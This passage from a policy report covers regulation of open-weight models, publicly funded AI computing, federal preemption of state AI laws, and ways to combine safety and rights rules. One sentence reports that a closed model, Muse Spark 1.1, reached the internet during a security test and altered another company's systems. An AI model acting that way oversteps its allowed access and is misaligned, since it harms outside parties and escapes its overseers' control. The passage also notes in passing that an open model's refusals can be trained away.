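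The exemption ends when a model counts as one of the most advanced, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though the last duty makes little sense for a company about to give the model away. The Commission's power to demand a recall also fits open models badly, because Birch, the hypothetical laboratory, could delete its own download page but not the copies on its users' computers.

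SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no general exception for open-weight models. But their revenue test favours developers that give models away, because a laboratory that earns little avoids the main duties. Meta's advertising revenue puts it well over the threshold, whatever it charges for its models.

American federal policy has changed direction several times. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, completed a review ordered by President Biden. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restricting them later, and recommended that the government monitor their marginal risk. At that time Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about a year. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the most advanced closed weights but not of published ones. The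 Trump administration dropped that rule within months, and its AI plan that summer encouraged open models.

The best open models turned out to be Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among them. In August 2026, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to the congressional report that Uren describes. That share is probably higher than in the market as a whole because OpenRouter's customers shop around between models, but the data also leaves out companies that run a model on their own machines. Among consumers, however, the Lowy Institute found that American models had 81% of AI app downloads in the third quarter of the year.

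After Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese companies for stealing American technology. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought some of these companies would almost certainly be added to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to them, and reported that Beijing was considering its own export limits. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), Washington had listed none of them by mid-October. The congressional report, published in November, recommended building up American open models. Amazon announced its first open model soon afterwards.

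The voluntary testing programme that Trump set up in June left out open models. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the unpublished rules define a covered model as a closed one with leading capabilities and national security risks. In August, officials told companies that they might extend the programme to open models (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). Leaving them out is backwards, because testing before release matters most for a model that nobody can withdraw afterwards.

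MacCarthy makes the same criticism, using Meta's models as an example. During a security test, the closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Under the programme's definition, version 1.2 would fall outside the review because Meta decided to publish its weights, although it could misbehave in the same way.

### Options for a release

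Suppose Birch has finished its training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to publish the weights. The government could leave the decision to Birch. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues for roughly this, on the ground that restrictions would harm innovation and liberty more than open models harm security. Leaving the decision to the developer is the right policy for the great majority of models, which add almost nothing to what criminals can already do. But for the few most capable ones, it lets a company make an irreversible decision when that company would benefit from the publicity and bear little of the harm.

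Staged release would slow Birch down without stopping it. Birch could sell access through its own servers for six months, watch how people misuse the model, let approved researchers examine the weights and then publish them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of this kind, with more openness as the evidence of safety improves. The delay gives software makers time to use the model to fix flaws in their products before attackers have it. This helps only if nobody else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, and with several Chinese laboratories close to one another in capability, somebody probably would. Staging also does little about a danger that lasts beyond six months, such as help with making a pathogen.

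A capability ceiling deals with that danger directly. Birch would test the model and could publish the weights unless it crossed a set threshold. Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and MacCarthy would ban the ones that fail. Birch would have to test a version with the refusals trained away, because an attacker would use that version. A closed model could pass because of its safeguards while an open model with identical abilities failed. The different results would reflect a real difference after release, when attackers can remove an open model's safeguards, though some supporters of open weights will call this discrimination.

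The immaturity of the tests is a stronger objection for open models than for closed ones, because if a test misses something, the developer of a closed model can add a safeguard the next day, but nobody can add one to an open model that has been released. This is a reason to leave a margin of safety below the ceiling. But the margin could easily become an excuse to ban anything useful, so officials should set a separate ceiling for each danger. The ceiling for hacking could rise as software makers fix their products, while the ceiling for biology should stay low until there are better defences.

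Liability would leave Birch free to publish but make it pay for harm. This could work reasonably well for accidents in ordinary use, such as an open model giving dangerous medical advice, although the court would have to decide whether Birch or the company that modified the model was at fault. It would work poorly for deliberate attacks, because investigators may never learn which model an attacker used, and Birch could not pay for the damage from an epidemic. Liability might also stop a university from publishing a harmless model because its lawyers feared a lawsuit. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes the opposite, a safe harbour that would protect those who meet its conditions from legal liability. Its value would depend almost entirely on how demanding the conditions were.

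The best combination seems to be a capability ceiling on open release, staged release for models just below it, and no limits on the rest. This would affect few developers today. A small company that distils a capable model for $1 million might still struggle to pay for testing, but a government institute could test the weights for free. AISI already does this for open models after their release, so the main change would be to test them earlier.

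None of these rules would bind Moonshot or Z.ai unless China agreed. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks Beijing might cooperate on biological weapons because they threaten China too. He also wants tighter controls on chips, which would limit how capable foreign models become. In November the Commerce Department extended its licensing rules for advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, partly because Chinese companies could rent the chips there (CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*).

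Banning American companies from using Chinese models would be a poor substitute. It would raise costs for firms like Airbnb, and criminals would be unlikely to obey it. Brookings expects a ban to invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate, as it thinks American tariffs on Chinese electric cars have done.

A narrower ban on models that have failed a test for catastrophic abilities is easier to defend. MacCarthy points out that most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on the servers of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) also argues that controls can work at the right chokepoints. Copies would still circulate, and a foreign intelligence service could easily find one. But a ban would make it considerably harder for novices who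 lack the equipment to run a large model at home, and concerns about biological misuse are largely about novices.

MacCarthy would also make safety testing a condition of selling any model in the United States, which he thinks would give China a reason to cooperate. This would put some pressure on Chinese laboratories, since they sell access to their models as well as giving the weights away, but very little on a laboratory that only gave its weights away.

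## Does public computing power spread control or spread danger?

An open-weight model is of little use without the chips to train or run it, and a few companies own most of those chips. Many supporters of antitrust and rights-based remedies therefore want governments to supply computing power. People who fear catastrophic harm worry that cheap public computing would help more organisations build dangerous models.

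"Public AI" can mean any of three policies. A government can arrange for researchers to use computers that others own, buy its own, or pay a public institution to train a model.

### Time on other people's computers

The main example of subsidised access is the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, started it as a pilot in January 2024. Companies, federal agencies and universities offer computing time, data and models, and researchers apply to use them. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) counts about 900 research teams and educators in the pilot's first two and a half years.

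The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026, and NSF is now making the programme permanent, according to Government Executive (2026). In September NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a national portal, train users and coordinate the suppliers. That money can't pay for computers, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The task force that designed NAIRR estimated in 2023 that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Instead of funding on that scale, the programme relies heavily on its partners. When the pilot began, Nvidia promised contributions worth $30 million and Microsoft $20 million, together more than NSF's award to San Diego.

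### Machines that governments own

Britain's largest public AI machine is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which opened in July 2025. It has about 5,400 Nvidia chips and cost the government £225 million. Academic researchers, small companies and government scientists apply for time on it.

California's SB 53 also called for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that must include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform", according to the text on Counsel Stack. That part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it, and the state left it out of its 2026 budget. Volunteers then formed a planning group with the approval of the responsible state agency, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). The group includes researchers from seven California universities, and its report is due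 by 1 January 2027.

The European Union has gone furthest. Its 19 "AI factories" are centres built around public supercomputers, which also help small companies and start-ups. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told Diário de Notícias in *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende* that some are running and others are under construction. One of the new machines, LUMI-AI in Finland, will cost €387.8 million.

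The EU also wants up to seven much larger "gigafactories". The German research ministry describes them as data centres with more than 100,000 AI processors each, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026). The planned investment is more than €30 billion, with up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments. Most of the public money is still uncertain. About €1 billion had been committed when bidding opened in July, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026). Eighteen of the 27 national governments have pledged about €3 billion in total, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. The Dutch government said in March that it had no room in its budget.

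Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reported that nobody had submitted a bid for the AI gigafactories by 22 October, three weeks before the original deadline. The organisers moved the deadline to 3 December for the larger sites and 4 February 2027 for the medium-sized ones, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Virkkunen called the delay "very regrettable" and hoped that projects could start within a year. She also said the Commission had expected four or five expressions of interest and received 77.

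### A model built by universities

In September 2025 two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model trained on a public supercomputer. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, which covers more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German. They left out text from websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect it, even if the request came after the text had been collected. Few commercial developers offer as much, and Apertus is evidence that a developer can respect such requests and still produce a working model.

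It is a modest model, though. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the usual rule, training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the EU's threshold and about a sixth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model a year earlier.

### The case for a public option

Narechania and Sitaraman see a public cloud as a complement or an alternative to structural separation and equal-access rules. If Birch can move to a public cloud, Northcloud, the hypothetical cloud company from earlier sections, has a reason not to raise its prices or let its service decline. Private competition should also keep the public service efficient. Narechania and Sitaraman cite Minneapolis, where city waste collectors became more productive after private companies began to compete with them.

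They claim only that a public cloud would "marginally increase competition", which is about right. NAIRR and Isambard-AI serve approved projects, so an ordinary customer of Northcloud can't switch to them. Europe's machines are more open to businesses, but a public cloud also needs enough capacity to take Northcloud's customers. If Northcloud has a million chips and the public cloud has 5,400, the public cloud fills up almost at once, and Northcloud can go on charging what it likes.

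A public alternative may work better for a large buyer that can build its own. KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the state's community colleges have asked California for $21 million to develop an independent AI network, which they say would cost a "fraction" of the price of commercial products. The University of California is considering something similar, although it signed another deal for ChatGPT in late November. Even a fairly basic system would strengthen the university's position in its next negotiation with OpenAI.

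Another argument is that public machines train people outside the companies. NSF says the NAIRR pilot made possible research that might otherwise have been difficult or impossible, but it was judging its own programme, and nobody has published a comparison with similar researchers who got no access. The argument is still persuasive, partly because threshold regulation needs people with this training. The FRONTIER Act would need verifiers independent of the AI industry, and government institutes need staff who understand how large models work. If people can learn this only at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, nearly every inspector will have worked for one of the companies under inspection.

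Corrigan gives a related reason to support researchers elsewhere. AT&T's laboratories invented the answering machine and the speakerphone, but the company kept both off the market because it feared they would hurt its main business. He also worries that nearly all American developers have focused on building larger language models, which leaves the country exposed if a different approach turns out to be better.

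### How much a public machine can train

The compute formula gives a rough idea of what these machines could do. The table assumes that each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and reaches 35% of that in practice, and that one project uses the entire machine without interruption. The third row describes a planned machine.

| Machine | Chips | Time to 10²⁵ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
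|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 61 days | 20 months |
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | 14 days | 4.5 months |
| An EU gigafactory | 100,000 | 3 days | 33 days |

Isambard-AI would have to turn away all its other users for 20 months to train a model that reaches the usual American threshold, and by then the model would be out of date. JUPITER, which EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) lists among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, could do it in less than five months. But the climate scientists, physicists and many others who use it would object.

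A gigafactory, by contrast, could train a model at the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about a month, or faster with newer chips. If the first ones open in 2028, the frontier will probably have moved well past that threshold by then. They would still give Europe a realistic chance of training a very capable model, which no public scheme offers today.

### Does the money reduce concentration?

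Narechania and Sitaraman warned that NAIRR could become a contract to buy computing from the same few cloud companies, entrenching them further. That has happened only in part, because the companies donate much of the computing they provide. But a student who learns on Microsoft's cloud will probably keep using it, and the companies can reduce their donations at any time.

Some new suppliers may be less concentrated. A start-up called National Compute combines capacity from smaller cloud companies such as Vultr and Crusoe and rents it out as needed. In October it planned to donate $100 million in computing credits to the federal Genesis Mission, which uses AI for scientific research, according to Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*. That is nearly three times NSF's five-year award. The same article says that large cloud companies often prefer long contracts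 with the biggest AI laboratories, so researchers may need a supplier like this more than another discount from Microsoft.

A government that buys its own supercomputer no longer depends on the cloud companies but still depends on a chip designer. Isambard-AI, JUPITER and the Swiss machine that trained Apertus all use Nvidia's chips. LUMI-AI will use AMD's, according to ITPro's *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*, and such orders help a challenger to Nvidia. But the sums are small beside the market. The whole €30 billion gigafactory plan equals about 19 days of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

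The gigafactories would not really be public either. Governments may provide at most 35% of the investment, mostly by agreeing in advance to buy computing time, and private consortia would provide the rest. Spain's consortium includes Telefónica, Banco Santander, the construction company ACS and Multiverse Computing. If its bid succeeds, it would add a competitor to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. But Multiverse sells its own AI models and would own part of a cloud that its rivals might rent, which is the same conflict of interest that Northcloud has. The EU should make equal access a condition of its funding, because it will have far less leverage once the building is finished.

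### More places to build and to steal

Anjney Midha, a co-founder of National Compute, has said that there should be thousands more companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. That goal is alarming to someone who thinks the next generation of models could help start an epidemic. Each new organisation that can train a frontier model might release it carelessly, misuse it or lose it to thieves.

If each site had an independent 2% chance per year of having a dangerous model stolen, the annual chance of at least one theft across five sites would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. Adding seven gigafactories would raise it to about 22%. The 2% is only an illustration, and the calculation overstates the danger if most of the new sites never hold a dangerous model.

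Academic computing centres may also be easier to break into, because they have thousands of users at many institutions and any of those users' passwords could be stolen. In May 2020 intruders used stolen login details to get into several European supercomputers, including one in Edinburgh, apparently to mine cryptocurrency. The operators had to cut off their users while they investigated.

More builders could also make the race more dangerous, as extra teams usually do in the model by Armstrong and his colleagues. A public laboratory has no shareholders, so it might worry less about losing and take more care. But politicians also talk about a race. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, said in October that Europe had lost the first part of the technological race but did not have to lose the second.

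### Conditions, size and safety research

Most public runs of general-purpose models are tiny, as defenders of public computing can point out. Small runs are less reassuring for models trained on biological data, for which President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10²³ operations. Isambard-AI could reach that in about 15 hours. A team could also use a public machine to train away the refusals of an open-weight model that someone else built, which takes very little computing.

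Access conditions are a better answer. The operator of a public machine knows who its users are, approves their projects in advance and can see how many chips each one uses. A developer knows less about the people who download its weights. The operator could require a safety review for any project that trains on sensitive biological data, whatever its size, and a pre-deployment evaluation for any very large run. If a model failed, the operator could keep its weights on a guarded system. These conditions matter more for public machines because a stand-alone public laboratory would have little revenue, so the American revenue tests would exempt it from the main duties.

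Public computing can also make private models safer. When Britain announced Isambard-AI in 2023, it promised the government's AI safety researchers priority access. In November 2026 the California agency responsible for CalCompute recommended using it for independent tests of advanced AI systems. Testing usually takes far less computing than training, so even a small machine could be useful. But outside researchers also need access to the model, which only its developer can give.

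The agency would fund CalCompute with a surcharge on the fees developers pay independent verifiers. If ten developers each paid $5 million a year, a 10% surcharge would raise $5 million. That would cover a lot of rented computing time for tests, but paying for a machine like Isambard-AI would take more than 50 years.

### One laboratory or many

Some researchers would rather put the most dangerous work in a single international laboratory, which they often compare to CERN, the European physics centre. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a version that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. A weaker version that worked alongside the companies might do useful research, but it would add a site and a competitor, so only the exclusive version addresses the proliferation objection.

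An exclusive laboratory would end the race and let governments concentrate their guards and inspectors on one place. But it would be the most attractive target in the world. By the earlier figures, a single site would be safer than 12 ordinary ones only if its chance of theft were below about 22% a year, which seems achievable. The greater danger is concentrated power, which is also the main objection to a single Western project. The laboratory would need a worldwide ban on training elsewhere, which China and the United States would both have to accept and enforce.

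CERN is not a very good precedent, because its founding treaty requires it to publish its results, and a laboratory with dangerous models would have to keep some of its work secret. The EU's gigafactories are a more recent test of how governments share a large machine. The EU is asking for up to seven, spread over at least seven countries, rather than one very large site, because governments are more willing to pay for a machine on their own territory.

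A more realistic arrangement would separate ordinary public computing from work on potentially dangerous models. Many universities and small companies could share machines like Isambard-AI under the access conditions described above. Governments that trust one another could jointly run one or two well-guarded sites to test the most capable models and store the weights of any that fail. These sites would not need to train a frontier model, so they would cost much less than a gigafactory and would not add another competitor in frontier AI.

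## Would a federal frontier AI law cancel state rights laws?

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and also includes a plan for a public computing cluster. Congress could cancel the developers' duties and leave the cluster alone, because the Constitution gives federal law priority over state law. Congress can write this displacement of state law, called preemption, into a statute. Even without such a clause, courts will set aside a state law that conflicts with a federal one.

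A preemption clause can work as a ceiling or a floor. Suppose a federal law gives developers 15 days to report a serious accident, and one state allows only five. Under a ceiling, the state can't enforce its shorter deadline. Under a floor it can, and the federal deadline would override only a longer one, such as 30 days. The clause's effect depends just as much on which subjects it covers. A ceiling limited to accident reports would not affect a state law on hiring software, but a ceiling on all AI regulation would cancel that law too.

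Congress has passed no general privacy law and no law on hiring software, so most American protections in these areas come from states and cities. Federal negotiators can therefore trade them away. Frontier developers want a single national rulebook, and a supporter of capability thresholds might accept broad preemption in exchange for compulsory safety audits. Those audits would not help a job applicant rejected by biased software, and preemption could cancel the state law that protects her.

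### Preemption with nothing in return

The earliest attempts at preemption offered nothing to either group of reformers. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans had opposed the ban, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that an attempt to put preemption in the annual defence bill also failed.

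President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

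The order did not cancel any state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, argues that a president has no power to do so. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement saying that federal law would override a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the FTC can't preempt state law either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

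But federal pressure may have worked without preemption. Colorado replaced its act before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department, though the legislature's long effort to amend the act may explain the change just as well. In February, the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to Utah's HB 286, which it called "unfixable". The bill, by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Colorado's act was a rights law and Utah's bill used a compute threshold, so the administration opposed both kinds of regulation.

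### The trade in the June draft

In March 2026 the White House published a framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called it "light on protection". Three months later, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered more protection in return for preempting state laws. Their draft Great American AI Act would have required twice-yearly audits of the largest frontier developers. It would also have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

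The draft spared state laws on civil rights, labour and consumer privacy, along with rules on how people use AI. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office acknowledged the draft would displace California's AB 2013, which makes developers publicly describe their training data, and parts of SB 942, the state's watermarking law for AI content. Artists and writers would have lost a source of information about what models were trained on, while the country gained audits meant to prevent catastrophe. The draft would probably also have barred future state laws requiring developers to check training data for bias.

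The Business Software Alliance and another technology trade group backed the draft. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, opposed it, as did Public Citizen and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants AI safeguards. That group's president, Brad Carson, called tying the states' hands "a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states predicted that technology companies would use the clause in court to get other state laws struck down.

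### What section 9(b) would reach

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, had a narrower clause. Section 9(b) of the text filed in the US House of Representatives would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and reports of safety incidents to government. Section 9(c) would preserve general laws that don't target AI developers, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for children, and states' control over their own purchases of AI.

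Section 9 would have cancelled mainly threshold laws. Rep. Trahan's office named SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets. New York City's hiring audit law would have survived because it applies to employers and doesn't address catastrophic risk. Section 9 would have displaced fewer laws than the June draft, but it had no expiry date.

The wording would have invited lawsuits. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so California could have argued that the law's obligations aren't "new". The sponsors clearly meant to displace SB 53, but a judge might give their summary less weight than the bill's text.

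The clause on incident reports is also broader than the clauses on disclosure and audits. The bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, which limits those two clauses. But the reporting clause covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and the bill treats nearly anyone who builds or trains a model as a developer. If a state required the makers of medical chatbots to report dangerous advice to its health department, a small chatbot company could argue that section 9(b) cancelled this duty, even though the federal act would not require the company to report anything. A court might well disagree, since the clause's heading mentions only frontier AI. Still, this is the most plausible way the July bill could undermine a law that protects ordinary consumers.

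The bill would also have freed some frontier companies from some safety duties. Suppose Birch, the hypothetical laboratory with $600 million in annual revenue, has spent $800 million on AI development in three years. SB 53 requires it to publish a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act requires frameworks and audits only from developers that have spent at least $1 billion, so Birch could have dropped its framework. It would still have had to publish a report on each new model and tell the federal government about serious incidents.

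States would have kept some power over the companies the federal rules covered. State attorneys general could have opted in to receive developers' reports and to seek fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

### Trahan's floor

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a rewritten bill that uses "floor preemption", meaning it would override state laws that protect people less than it does and leave stronger ones in place. This should remove most of the threat to rights laws, though she had not released the full text by the end of the month.

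The table compares the three versions. The last column relies on the summary.

| State or city law | June draft | July bill, section 9(b) | November floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Replaced by federal rules | Displaced on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Stand where stricter |
| California AB 2013 (training data) | Displaced | Probably stands | Should stand |
| California SB 942 (watermarks) | Partly displaced | Probably stands | Should stand |
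| Colorado's notices, New York City's hiring audits | Probably stand | Stand | Should stand |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Any rules on building models displaced | Any duties in the three areas displaced | Should stand where stricter |

Connecticut's SB 5 is a broad AI law that Governor Ned Lamont signed in 2026. None of the three versions would cancel the whole law, so judges would have to examine it provision by provision. Any rule about how a business uses AI would survive. The July bill would cancel a duty on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, but the floor could leave that duty in place if it were stricter than the federal one.

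A floor also requires someone to decide which law is stricter. SB 53's main duties cover Birch, and the federal ones don't. The federal duties would cover a laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years, but SB 53's main duties wouldn't. Neither law is more protective in every case, so Congress should tell courts to compare duties one at a time. Otherwise, a company could argue that SB 53 is weaker overall and should be preempted entirely.

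### OpenAI's reverse federalism

Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to shield it from state AI laws and proposed a "voluntary partnership" with the federal government. By June 2026 OpenAI was proposing mandatory rules. Under what it calls reverse federalism, states would first develop similar frontier safety laws, and Congress would then adopt that approach nationally. OpenAI's June blueprint starts from SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 and adds a federal testing role. With the federal framework in place, Congress would "preempt state laws that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks".

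The blueprint would set a fairly narrow ceiling on state law. It would leave states free to act on matters beyond frontier safety, and its examples are youth protection, energy and AI education. It doesn't mention discrimination, privacy or work. Khan notes that these harms drive most AI regulation and impose continuing costs on companies that sell AI products. She thinks a narrow definition of safety is defensible but convenient for developers. She expects years of lawsuits over where frontier safety ends and consumer protection begins, unless Congress defines "the same frontier safety risks" precisely.

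Khan's stronger objection is about timing. Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but the tests the blueprint relies on will take years to develop. If preemption came first, SB 53 would be gone before its replacement worked. A simple solution would be to delay preemption until the federal rules are operating.

Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states could create a national standard even without Congress by passing laws that "mirror one another". He warned against "policy creep" beyond published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. Gizmodo, citing Politico, described this as a state-by-state lobbying effort to make the rules as favourable to OpenAI as possible.

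The strategy is attractive because three large states have already passed similar laws. But Lehane's own example weakens his case for discipline, because Illinois introduced the independent audits he now calls essential. If it had copied California's law exactly, no state would have required them.

### What each side wants

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, argues that companies can't comply with different AI rules in every state. Its chief economist counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. He estimated that federal preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast. The estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions and predates the FRONTIER Act by eight months. That act would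 displace only a few frontier safety laws, so it could deliver little of the estimated gain.

CCIA president Matt Schruers gave a good example of conflicting state rules at a panel in Washington on 1 December. Some state laws require services to check users' ages, while others restrict the personal data needed for those checks. Such conflicts can be especially costly for small companies. Even the July bill would not have solved this problem, because section 9(c) expressly protects state rules on age verification.

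Butler told the same panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them in federal law. If the federal law were strong enough, it would become the common standard, and courts could settle direct conflicts without a broad preemption clause. This approach would protect frontier and rights laws, but it would give the industry little reason to support a bill.

Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Section 9(b) would have divided authority in a similar way, displacing the core of his own bill. He objected mainly to a freeze like the one in the June draft, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

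### After the midterms

In September, Obernolte hoped the House would hold a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and vote in December. By 1 December, Trahan was still reworking the bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, she will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. That is enough to pass a federal floor in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. A floor would also be hard to reconcile with the White House's "minimally burdensome" standard. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or roughly 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trahan might have to accept a ceiling on frontier safety to get Trump's signature, which would revive the July bargain. Fiefia and Butler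 both doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

Until Congress overrides them, the state laws remain in force. Fiefia, who won a seat in the Utah Senate, plans to bring his bill back next session. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have won full control of six more states, so more state AI laws are likely. Those laws would give the industry more reason to want a national rulebook, and rights groups would have more to lose if it broadly barred stricter state rules.

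## How could the two toolkits be combined?

A federal floor like Trahan's would leave safety laws and rights laws in force side by side, with different enforcers and no common plan. Lawmakers could instead use the same threshold, licence, audit, measurement or agency for both safety and rights duties.

Suppose Alder, the laboratory in which the cloud company Northcloud has a 20% stake, earns $2 billion a year and has trained a model, using 3 × 10²⁶ operations, that is unusually good at finding software flaws. As before, Northcloud also sells its own model and rents chips to Alder's rival Birch.

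### One threshold, two sets of duties

In the simplest design, a developer that crosses a single threshold takes on both safety and fair-access duties. Alder would have to publish a safety framework and serve its customers on equal terms. Vipra and Korinek come closest to advocating this design, since they would consider standards for safety, price and equal access for leading developers.

These duties conflict when Alder chooses its customers. A safety regulator would want it to check who they are and keep the hacking features from anyone it hasn't checked, while a fair-access rule would make it serve nearly everyone. The law could require Alder to accept any customer that meets its published safety conditions, and to hold Northcloud to the same conditions. The two duties would then support each other, because a company that must write down in advance its safety reasons for refusing customers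 has more trouble inventing them later.

If 40 security companies qualify and Alder can supervise only ten, it needs a queue or a lottery. Otherwise, Northcloud's partners will probably come first.

The bigger problem is that training compute roughly indicates danger but doesn't indicate market power. If Birch trained an equally large model and had 2% of the customers, it would have the same access duties as a dominant company. Northcloud, which controls the chips, would escape those duties if its own model fell below the compute threshold. Lawmakers could add a second trigger for market power, but they would then have, in effect, two laws that share a form.

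### A licence with conditions

If Alder needed permission to release its model, officials could attach conditions on ownership and prices. For example, they might require Northcloud to cut its stake to 5% and Alder to charge Birch no more than it charges Northcloud. Narechania and Sitaraman's case for licences gives this approach some support, since government can ask for fair prices in return for limiting entry.

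Price regulation might even help safety. If a regulator lets Alder recover its costs, Alder can spend another $100 million on testing, raise its prices by about 5%, and lose nothing. This works only if its competitors have similar costs, because otherwise its customers will leave.

A combined licence risks letting officials and companies trade one goal for another. Alder might offer lower prices in return for a lenient reading of a poor safety test result, or officials might hold up a safe model to get a price cut. Congress could prevent much of this by letting officials refuse a licence only on safety grounds and having them punish other breaches with fines. But the ownership and pricing conditions get their force from the threat of refusal, so the combined licence would then lose most of its advantage over separate laws.

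Public ownership raises the same difficulty more acutely. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the shares into a public fund. Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) reports his estimate that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, which implies paying out about 5% of it annually. The article also quotes people who said the plan would drive companies abroad. If the government owned half of Alder and also decided whether to approve its models, each refusal would reduce the value of the government's own shares.

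### Auditors for safety and rights

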